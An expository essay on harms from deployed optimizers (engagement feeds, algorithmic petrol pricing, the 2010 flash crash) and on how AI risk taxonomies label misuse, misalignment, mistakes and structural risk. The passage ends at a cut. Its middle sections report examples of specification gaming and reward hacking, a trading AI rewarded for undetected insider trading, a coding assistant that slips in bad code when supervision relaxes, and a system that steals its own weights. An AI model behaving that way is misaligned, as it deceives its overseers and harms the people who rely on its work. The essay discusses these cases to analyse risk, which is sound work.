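# Misuse, misalignment and the harms of deployed optimizers: engagement ranking, pricing algorithms and flash crashes

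## Optimizers, objectives and the people around them

A deployed optimizer is a system in use that repeatedly chooses actions to raise a measured quantity, such as clicks, profit or trades executed. Social networks use them to rank posts, sellers use them to set prices, and investment firms use them to buy and sell. Most of the time they do roughly what their owners want. Some also cause harm that is hard to blame on anyone, because no user meant to hurt people and no part of the software broke.

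A social network might rank each person's feed by how likely that person is to click, reply or keep scrolling. If people keep using the product, the company gets what it wanted, but *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) lists excessive engagement among the objectives that can expose users to harms like addiction.

German petrol stations gained wide access to automated pricing software in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that in markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted it. Drivers paid more, though the two owners need not have agreed on a price.

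The last case is the market crash of 6 May 2010, when an investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered to end the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

It is not obvious who did wrong in these cases. One can blame the social network for chasing engagement, but most businesses want their customers to come back. Each station owner bought a pricing tool and used it to price petrol. The exchange operator CME called the futures seller's orders "both legitimate and consistent with market practices" and put them at 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, in a statement that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduced. An exchange is not a neutral judge of its own customers, but the regulators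 who investigated the crash also described the sale as a hedge, a trade that protects an existing position against losses.

### The objective and the goal behind it

The objective of a deployed optimizer is the quantity its builders set it to raise. The goal is what they, or the people around the system, hope to get by raising it. An objective that stands in for some other goal is a proxy.

An optimizer's objective can be only loosely linked to whether it helps people. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a scoring model that helps a company choose among candidate versions of a chatbot, partly by predicting whether a user will return within six hours. The label counts any return as a success, even when users come back because the assistant didn't solve their problem. The company therefore uses the score only to choose which candidates to include in its limited number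 of experiments, and relies on randomized trials and human review before a launch. The score may still screen out a version that would have helped people, and no experiment would then reveal the loss.

Some measures of engagement are probably better than this one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, suggests that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, which is plausible for a service that people pay for and can cancel. But the study models what people choose to watch, and it assumes the link between retention and welfare without testing it.

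A loose proxy does most of its damage under pressure. Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of goal-directed systems, adopts a division of the law into four mechanisms by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The six-hour label can illustrate all of them:

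- *Regressional.* The proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. The chatbot with the best return rate owes some of its score to luck or to irrelevant causes, so it will probably help people less than the score suggests.
- *Extremal.* Strong optimization leads into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Among ordinary chatbots the helpful ones may well get more return visits. Among chatbots tuned hard for return visits, the winner could be one that never quite finishes an answer.
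- *Causal.* Helping people brings them back, but bringing them back with a notification does not help them.
- *Adversarial.* Somebody with a stake in the score learns to manipulate it, for instance a product team whose bonus depends on the return rate.

The extremal mechanism is the most worrying for a system already in use, because weak optimization may give no sign that the proxy is about to fail. The full system can therefore go wrong even if a pilot test found no problems.

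*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works out when more optimization stops helping. Let *G* be the true goal, *M* the proxy and ξ the error that separates them. Optimization is modelled as keeping only the options whose proxy score falls in the top fraction α, and it gets stronger as α shrinks towards zero. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of *G* and ξ, meaning how often extreme values occur. If *G* has the heavier tail, the highest-scoring options are mostly very good, and optimizing harder keeps helping. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of *G*, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the remaining options falls to zero, and further optimization achieves nothing. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative, and raising the cut-off on *M* lowers the expected value of *G*. It would be hard to tell which case applies to a real feed,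 because the company logs clicks but has no comparable record of whether people were better off.

A related idea is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such failures to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm makes the problem worse, because it can find loopholes that a poorer one would miss.

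This definition depends on what the designer intended, which makes it hard to apply to the opening cases. The station owner wanted profit and got it. The investor wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and did, but presumably didn't want to sell them into a collapsing market. Whether the feed games its specification depends on what the company wanted. If the company wanted satisfied users, engagement was a bad proxy for that. If it wanted engagement, the system worked as intended, and the gap is between the company's objective and somebody else's interests.

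### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the person whose activity causes it. That person therefore has little reason to take it into account. Kulynych and colleagues use the word a little more broadly, to cover serious effects of a system on its users as well as on non-users and the environment.

They also define the externality mathematically. In their model, a well-meaning provider values both its own gain and the social benefit *B*, but can only estimate *B*. It picks the settings θ\* that look best by that estimate. With full knowledge it would have picked other settings, θ°. The externality is the difference in true benefit, Δ*B* = *B*(θ\*) − *B*(θ°), and it is negative when the provider's ignorance leaves people worse off. For one class of benefit functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that the loss grows roughly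 with the square of the error in the estimate when that error is small. The model assumes good will. A provider that gains by shifting harm onto others will probably do more damage than one that merely guesses wrong.

Kulynych and colleagues' main example is Leonia, New Jersey, a town close to a bridge into New York City. When the highway was busy, the navigation app Waze helped individual drivers by sending them through Leonia, but the town filled with traffic at rush hour. They estimate that the route through town became faster once the highway stretch took more than four minutes. Leonia closed its streets to non-local traffic for a time, which turned out to be illegal.

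The residents of Leonia had no say in any of this. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) points out that Waze has no explicit way of hearing from people who suffer from its routes but do not use the app. The paper objects to treating such effects as accidents or poor design choices. It suggests, less charitably, that the company may be unable or unwilling to address them, or may have no incentive to.

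### Four roles and one excuse

A deployed optimizer involves or affects at least four kinds of people: the developer who builds it, the deployer who runs it for a purpose, the user who interacts with it, and the third party who is affected without taking part. The law already distinguishes some of these roles. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines a "provider" as one who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone scrolling a feed at home is not a deployer.

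One company can both build and run an optimizer, as a social network does with its own feed. In the petrol case, many stations instead bought their software from an outside firm, a2i Systems (Harrington, 2024).

| Role | Feed | Petrol prices | Market crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The social network | a2i Systems | Whoever wrote the selling program |
| Deployer | The social network | The station owner | The investor |
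| User | The person scrolling | The station's staff | The investor's trader |
| Third party | People who suffer from what the feed spreads | Drivers who buy petrol | Other investors |

People usually defend an optimizer that has done harm by saying that it optimized for the objective it was given. The strength of this defence depends on who offers it.

When a developer says that a system did what it was told, they mean that the code has no bug. Kulynych and colleagues use a scheme from the software engineer Michael Jackson, in which the *requirements* describe what should become true in the world, the *specification* describes what the machine must do to bring that about, and the *program* carries out the specification. A system that did what it was told has a correct program, but the developer may still have written a bad specification, or a good specification for a bad requirement. The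 AI Act does ask providers to look beyond their own instructions and consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes interactions with other AI systems. But the term covers only uses that depart from the intended purpose, so it doesn't cover an owner who sets petrol prices with petrol-pricing software.

When a deployer says the program only did what it was told, the defence can come close to an admission, since the deployer gave the instructions. The investor in 2010 could have sold the contracts as a single block, handed the job to a broker or managed the sale personally. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor instead chose a program that fed in orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A station owner has more of an excuse, because one owner's instructions did not settle the outcome. The later version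 of the petrol study that Harrington quotes found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

Users also train the system, mostly without knowing it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a content-moderation campaign for the social good. The recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign, and the platform became more engaging, an effect that outlasted the campaign. Neither the users nor the people who planned the campaign had asked for that. A company that says users only got what they clicked on is therefore treating clicks as instructions, even though users don't know what they are instructing the system to do.

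Third parties gave the system no instructions. The residents of Leonia, the drivers buying fuel and the other investors in the 6 May flash crash can accept that the software did what it was instructed to do and still have a complaint against whoever instructed it.

The excuse also moves attention away from people altogether. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) returns to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 argument about computers as scapegoats. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the harm but intends nothing. A second barrier she described, "many hands", makes it more tempting to blame the computer. So many people contribute to a large system that it is often unclear which of them should answer for it. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made it harder to tell,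 as developers now build on models that other companies trained. However, they regard tracing the harm as a technical problem that people can solve, and don't accept the difficulty as a reason to give up.

### Why the label matters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind, distinguishes four kinds of AI risk. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the system. Misalignment is harm that comes from the system's own learned behaviour or training signal, for reasons its designers would not endorse. A mistake is harm that the system causes because it lacked the information or ability to foresee it. Structural risk is harm that comes from incentives and interactions among several actors, and that changing any one actor or system would not have prevented.

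Shah and colleagues chose these categories to group harms that need similar safeguards, and they acknowledge that the labels overlap and leave gaps. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, classifies much the same harms by who is responsible. A label can therefore indicate both what safeguards a harm needs and who is responsible for it.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) connect how people see a risk to how they try to reduce it. Those who see misuse will want to change a malicious person's motives or cut off that person's access, while those who see an accident will want a more careful or competent engineer. On the structural view, replacing the malicious person or the engineer would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became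 so steep than what set off the slide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars shows how the choice of explanation can change the remedy. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which implied that the remedy was better vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. Better vision would not have changed those pressures, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe look instead to regulation and legal liability, which affect everyone in the business.

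The label also affects how much blame people assign. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. If most people hear the word that way, a company whose feed has harmed its users has good reason to prefer that label.

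## What each taxonomy asks before it assigns a label

A company can claim the "structural" label only if its case passes the test for that label, and the tests vary between taxonomies. To apply a taxonomy, someone starts with certain facts about the case, answers one or more questions about them, and gets a label. Two people can agree on every fact and still reach different labels because they answered different questions.

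The traffic that Waze sent through Leonia makes a convenient trial case, since nobody there meant any harm.

### Misuse, accident and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, most clearly when they had malicious motives. An accident meant that a system behaved in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Analysts chose between the two labels by asking whether a person or a machine went wrong in the event just before the harm.

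Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that this covers only the last step in a causal chain. Their example is the railways of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways meant that governments could mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen a war that, many argue, came largely from defensive decisions. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But if this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

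The structural perspective adds two questions. The first is whether a technology changes people's circumstances in ways that push even competent, well-meaning people towards harmful or risky choices. The second is whether existing incentives and institutions shaped how people built or used the technology. Answering these questions takes many more facts than assigning either of the two older labels. An analyst has to know who the competitors were, what each stood to gain, and what the law let them do.

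Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved differently. In Leonia, that depends on what drivers would have done if Waze alone had stopped sending them through town, which can't be determined from the app's code or its designers' motives. If they would have switched to another app with the same routes, the problem was structural. Otherwise, the traffic would presumably have thinned, and residents could reasonably blame Waze.

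Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure a perspective and want it to complement the other two, so one can look at the same harm in all three ways, as they did with the Uber crash. However, they don't say by whose standards a use is unethical, or whose intentions a system has to depart from before its behaviour counts as "unintended".

### Harm against the developer's intent

Shah and colleagues focus mainly on the developer's intent. They define misuse as harm that a user causes intentionally and misalignment as harm that a system causes "knowingly", in both cases against the developer's intent. Their paper is about harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity, but they say that their four areas apply to harms from AI in general, so it is fair to try them on traffic.

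Shah and colleagues classify a harm as misuse only if the user wants it and the developer does not. "User" here includes anyone who asks the system for something, modifies it or deploys it, so it also covers the people that the AI Act calls deployers. Shah and colleagues compare their definition to a 2018 definition of "malicious use" by Miles Brundage and others, which covers anyone who deploys AI to undermine somebody else's security and does not mention the developer. A developer who builds and runs a system in order to hurt people would meet the 2018 definition of malicious use, but not Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse.

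Misalignment is harder to test for because it is unclear what it means for software to know something. Shah and colleagues therefore replace "knowingly" with a more exact condition. They call a system misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic* reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in its training process. The system doesn't have to put the factor into words. The factor also counts as intrinsic if a probe, a small model trained to read a larger model's internal activity, can predict it. Shah and colleagues compare this to unconscious biases, which influence what people do even if they can't describe those biases.

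An *extrinsic* reason lies in the environment. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death to someone who is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, and the harm depends on a fact that nobody told the system, so the joke is a mistake and not misalignment. If the user had mentioned the funeral, and the system had told the joke anyway because people rewarded dark humour during training, it would probably count as misalignment.

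Intrinsic reasons can come from wrong inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, or from flaws in the model's beliefs and goals that have some other cause. Shah and colleagues admit that these may be hard to separate. In one of their examples, developers train a system to trade shares. They reward it for making money and penalize it when they catch it trading on inside information, so they also reward insider trading that they don't catch. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent step. In ordinary English, a trader who believes this is not knowingly doing wrong, but for Shah and colleagues the system still "knows", because the reward for undetected fraud was part of its training. Their notion of misalignment is therefore much wider than deception.

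They trace misalignment to specification gaming and to goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results in new situations. A programming assistant can have both problems. Suppose its developers reward it for each code change that goes into use. The reward is flawed, because bad code sometimes gets through review. It is also ambiguous, because a system whose goal is to write good code and a system whose goal is to get its changes accepted may behave alike while reviewers watch closely. Once the developers relax their supervision, only the second system starts to slip in bad code.

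Shah and colleagues argue that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs, because both sources lie inside the system. For the other three areas, they say, assessors have to look at the wider circumstances in which people use it. The claim about misalignment seems only half right. Examining Waze's software could show that it chooses routes by the driver's travel time and gives no weight to residents, but not whether the designers would endorse that reason. To find that out, someone would have to ask them or read their emails.

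### Short causes and long ones

Shah and colleagues use the same broad idea of what a system knows to separate mistakes from misalignment. For a harm to count as a mistake, the user must also not have asked for it or intended it, since that would be misuse. The system must have caused it through a fairly short sequence of outputs, so that the social setting stayed roughly constant. In one real example, AI systems failed to recognize sarcasm and advised adding glue to pizza so that the cheese sticks. In a hypothetical one, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

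Shah and colleagues describe structural risk in two ways that do not quite match. In their summary, it covers harms that no change to a single actor or system would have prevented. In their fuller discussion, it covers harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over such a long period that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it.

A harm that takes a long time doesn't always involve many actors. One of the paper's examples is AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships. This happens slowly, but a single popular app could do it to its own users, and changing that app would help them. A market crash, by contrast, involves many actors but takes only minutes, unless one traces its cause back through the years in which the market took shape.

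Shah and colleagues don't set out their tests as a sequence, but one can run them as follows:

1. Did the user want the harm, when the developer did not? If so, it is misuse.
2. Did the harm come from something in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse? If so, it is misalignment.
3. Did a short sequence of outputs cause the harm, for reasons the system had no way to know? If so, it is a mistake.
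4. Did the harm build up over time from the behaviour of several actors, so that changing one of them would not have prevented it? If so, it is a structural risk.

The traffic in Leonia may not qualify for any of the four labels. No driver wanted to hurt the town. Waze chose routes that saved drivers time, a reason its designers would almost certainly endorse. The traffic came back at rush hour, so no short sequence of outputs caused it. And if drivers had no equally good app, changing Waze alone would have solved the problem.

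This doesn't refute the scheme, since Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real cases to be mixtures. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Shah and colleagues would respond with safeguards against both misuse and misalignment.

They also exclude mistakes and structural risks from the paper. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI. They set structural risks aside because each tends to need its own approach, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is poorly placed to provide. These choices make sense for a developer writing about what developers can do, but people who apply the four labels to deployed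 optimizers will find a careful account of misalignment and only a short list of examples for structural risk.

In this scheme, misuse and misalignment both require harm against the developer's intent, so neither label applies when a company knows its product hurts people and accepts this.

### A tree of questions about the creators

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms by accountability. The questions are whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who draw fault trees to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Each question has a yes and a no branch, so every harm fits somewhere in the tree. They concede that this alone is worth little, because one could also sort every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

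A harm enters the tree if AI causes it on the scale of a society. Harms to individuals qualify if they are widespread enough. The questions then run in this order:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*.
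3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *willful indifference*.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponization*. If so, it is Type 6, *state weaponization*.

Critch and Russell do not begin by asking about intent. They point out that when several systems with different objectives interact, there may be no well-defined creator's intent. They give the 2010 flash crash as an example of Type 1, because trading algorithms from many companies interacted to produce it.

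In one of Critch and Russell's invented stories, scientists release an algorithm that predicts things about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those people then can't find work and turn to theft, while the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests feed back into its predictions. Critch and Russell file the story under diffusion of responsibility even though an identifiable team wrote the algorithm, so being accountable must take more than being the author. The question in the tree covers only who created the technology, while the explanation beside it also covers who used it, and the answer will often depend on which wording is applied.

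Types 3 and 4 are the most relevant to a company that runs an optimizer. In a story about Type 3, a company offers an assistant that suggests email replies and privately explains its suggestions to the user. The assistant learns from which suggestions users send, and users send more of them when the explanations make them nervous about offending the other person. Years later, much of the population has become anxious and distrustful. The creators wish they had asked users how they felt about their email as well as measuring how much they used the product.

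In the story about Type 4, a company called X-corp uses automated A/B testing, which tries out different settings to see which win more users. The system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, partly because nobody can work out what the testing system is doing.

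The two systems do much the same thing, but the people in charge expected different outcomes. A harm can therefore move from Type 3 to Type 4 without any change to the code, once a company learns what its product does and keeps running it. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the label stays the same unless this knowledge changes what the company would endorse.

Leonia is probably too small to count as a society, but the case is easy to label if one applies the decision tree anyway. A single company ran Waze, and it presumably expected to change how people drive but not to do serious harm. That makes the case Type 3, which Critch and Russell illustrate with a popular product that creates problems and partly solves them, but only for its own users. One could argue for willful indifference after the residents complained.

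The tree is less helpful for malicious users because its questions are about creators. Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponization is delivery-drone software that someone repurposes so that the drones carry explosives. Either that person counts as a creator of the new weapon, or the harm belongs in Type 2, which includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype.

### Separate answers about the cause

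*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks, usually known as the MIT AI Risk Repository. It classifies the cause of each risk by three independent questions rather than giving it a single label. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that caused the risk. *Intent* is whether the risk was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues found enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks this way, with an "other" option for unclear cases.

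| Question | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

The shares describe how people write about AI risk, so the 42% figure does not mean that AI systems cause 42% of the harm. For an earlier version with 1,612 risks, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). If a framework attributed a decision by the AI's managers to the AI itself, they coded the risk as the AI's. The shares were almost the same in that version, which suggests that newer frameworks attribute risks in much the same way as older ones. The database also does not record how likely or severe a risk is, and nobody has formally tested whether outside coders would classify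 the risks the same way.

The definition of intent is the most important detail for deployed optimizers. Slattery and colleagues count an outcome as intentional if it was expected, whether or not anyone wanted it. If a company expects its testing to harm users, the harm is intentional even if the company did not set out to hurt them. An AI system that seizes resources to pursue its own goal could also cause intentional harm, even if no human intended it.

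In Leonia, the timing is clear, but the entity and intent are not. The app suggested the routes and people chose to drive them, so the best answer for entity may be "other", which Slattery and colleagues now define to include risks that arise from the interaction between humans and AI. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* still uses the vaguer wording "some other reason or ambiguous". Intent is unclear because the traffic was probably unexpected at first and expected later, as when a Type 3 case turns into Type 4.

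None of the three questions is about how many actors took part. Slattery and colleagues deal with that in a separate taxonomy, which sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers multi-agent risks, including collusion and cascading failures, but only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed include it. Most general frameworks of AI risk are therefore little help in classifying high prices or a market crash.

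Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the idea of separate answers further. Chin finds the existing ways of categorizing catastrophic risks "fairly subjective" and describes each risk along seven dimensions. Two of them, intent and entity, resemble the questions in the MIT repository. The other five are:

- *Competency.* Did the system succeed at something people did not want, or fail at something they did want?
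- *Polarity.* Did one agent cause the harm, or did it come from the interactions of several?
- *Linearity.* Did the harm follow a simple chain of causes, or did it involve feedback loops and cascades?
- *Reach.* Did it stay mostly with those who took part, or spill over onto outsiders?
- *Order.* Was it a direct effect, or the consequence of an earlier effect?

This describes Leonia better than any single label does. The software did its job competently, and the harm reached people who weren't using it. But classifying each dimension separately is still subjective. Chin classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning the harm stays mostly with those directly involved, though most victims of a released pathogen would surely be bystanders.

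### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Policymakers are more likely to meet a simple division into three. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Inside Privacy's legal blog post *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use means intentionally using AI to cause harm, a malfunction occurs when a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters, and systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread deployment.

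Bengio and colleagues place cyberattacks, manipulation, criminal uses and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and discuss the labour market and human autonomy under systemic risks. Their malfunctions category includes both unreliable systems and loss of control, so it combines much of what Shah and colleagues separate into mistakes and misalignment. One can apply it without deciding whether the reason for a harm was intrinsic.

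If a system stays within its intended parameters and causes harm that nobody intended, only the systemic category is left in Bengio and colleagues' taxonomy. According to Inside Privacy's summary, that category depends on how widely people use the technology, not on whether changing one actor would have helped. A harm from one dominant company's product could therefore be systemic for Bengio and colleagues but not structural as Shah and colleagues' summary defines it.

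The report covers only AI that can do many kinds of tasks, so it excludes software that just sets petrol prices or plans routes. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. The categories can still be applied to simpler systems, but they were not designed for that.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the paper version of the French textbook chapter that sorts risks by responsibility, also use three categories, with misalignment in place of malfunctions. They define misalignment as an AI system pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, "irrespective of developer intentions". If a system does exactly what its developer wants, and for reasons the developer endorses, Grey and Segerie could still call it misaligned, while Shah and colleagues would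 not, however bad it is for everyone else. Grey and Segerie are not fully consistent, since they also say that misalignment occurs despite good human intentions.

Critch and Russell have a separate type for willful indifference, where a company knowingly accepts harm. Grey and Segerie instead treat corporate indifference as an amplifier that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Under their taxonomy, a harm that a company knowingly accepts for profit therefore still needs another label.

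The table sets out the question that decides the label in each taxonomy, and the people or systems whose intent matters to the answer.

| Taxonomy | Deciding question | Whose intent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Would the risk stay about the same if one person or organization behaved differently? | The misuser's for misuse, an unspecified person's for accidents, nobody's for structure |
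| Shah and colleagues | Did the harm come from a hostile user, from the system's own learned reasons, from missing information, or from several actors over time? | The developer's, and for misuse also the user's |
| Critch and Russell | Was a unified group accountable for the technology, and what did it expect and want? | The creators' |
| Slattery and colleagues | Did a human or an AI cause the risk, was it an expected outcome, and did it come before or after deployment? | That of whoever pursued the goal, human or AI |
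| Chin | Where does the risk fall on each of seven dimensions? | The misuser's, on one dimension only |
| Bengio and colleagues | Did someone set out to do harm, did the system fail, or did the harm come from widespread use? | The malicious user's, and an unspecified person's for "intended parameters" |
| Grey and Segerie | Does the main responsibility lie with a person, with the AI system, or with interactions among many? | The user's for misuse; the developer's does not matter for misalignment |

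## Whether intent is the right thing to sort by

All of these taxonomies depend at some point on what somebody wanted. That works well for a terrorist or a software bug, but people also cause many harms that they foresee without wanting.

### A harm that Bob accepts

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) starts from three common definitions. A bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if it happened through error and the people in power did not want it. Grace applies these definitions to an invented businessman, Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy.

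Bob's business will thrive if he buys the AI system and struggle if he doesn't. But such systems also gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if this goes on, they will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, just as businesses use petrol vehicles even when their leaders expect climate change to be a catastrophe. Eventually the AI systems spend all the resources in the universe on thriving 21st-century businesses.

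This outcome looks like misalignment because it satisfies the AI systems' strange values. It also looks like misuse, since it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. The legislators who left the choice to Bob may have done so by accident. Bob gets a good business, the AI systems get the future they value, and everyone else loses. Grace concludes that it may make no sense to trace an outcome to one party's values.

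Defenders of the taxonomies can accept much of this, since Shah and colleagues already expect mixtures. The example raises a harder problem with the word "wanted". Bob wants a better business and merely accepts the worthless future that comes with it. He is a misuser only if accepting an outcome counts as wanting it, and the three definitions leave that open. The stakes are lower with an ordinary feed or pricing program, but its owner can face the same choice between a private gain and somebody else's loss.

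### Side effects and accidents

David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticizes the simpler division into accidents and misuse in the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction). Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, ignoring the harm to others, as they would any unregulated technology with large externalities. Calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have predicted it, but Krueger writes in the comments that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The word "misuse" suggests a villain, and Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In Krueger's view, most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

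Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that it still matters whether the people who switched on the AI wanted the catastrophe. Newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI are about villains, so Byrnes needs a word for unintended catastrophes. Byrnes also doubted that calling something an "accident" excuses anyone. If a driver shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into an IKEA, people call it an accident and still blame the driver.

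In the same exchange, Rohin Shah remarked about Boeing that calling something an "accident" can assign blame, while calling it "structural" can remove it. Shah limited this to deployed products and agreed that in other settings "accident" implies a lack of blame. Krueger called it a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that make them careless.

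Much of this dispute is about connotations, and each side is probably right about how some listeners understand the words. Byrnes ended up agreeing that accident and misuse are a poor dichotomy. If two countries each used a very capable AI to try to win a war, and humanity died in the crossfire, both systems would have done what the generals wanted, but Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

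A more substantial disagreement is over what "intended" means. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, proposed sorting disasters by whether the developers intended them. Krueger asked whether that meant the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of their actions. On the first reading, Bob's worthless future is unintended and gets the same label as a harm nobody could have foreseen, while on the second, Bob gets the same label as a terrorist. Seb Farquhar, also in the comments, placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse, a category that a two-way division lacks.

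"Structural" is not a good name for this missing middle. Krueger believes the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* as a primer. But that post follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe in treating structure as a perspective, so it rejects the question of what share of the risk is structural. Asking how much incentives contributed to a harm helps explain why people took a risk, but not whether they knew about it, because the same incentives could be present either way.

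*Clarifications* said that the Uber crash could be described well as an accident risk. A reader objected that the engineers must have realized the car would be less safe without its emergency brake. An author of the post later agreed that the crash was not simply an accident, and wrote that harm can come from malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often from "a complicated mixture of all three". Each harm could be labeled by its main cause, but the author thought this unclear and probably unnecessary. That is sensible advice for someone trying to prevent the next crash, but it is less useful to a court, which has to decide whether the engineers were at fault.

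There is also a reason to keep the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. Someone who wanted to seize power with such a system would need it to follow instructions, so a technique that makes AI more obedient can reduce the risk of misalignment while increasing the risk of misuse. They argue that many current techniques plausibly do this. A developer who merged the two categories could easily miss the trade-off. But the argument is about operators who intend harm and systems with goals of their own, so it gives little guidance about operators who accept some harm without intending it.

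### The law's ladder of mental states

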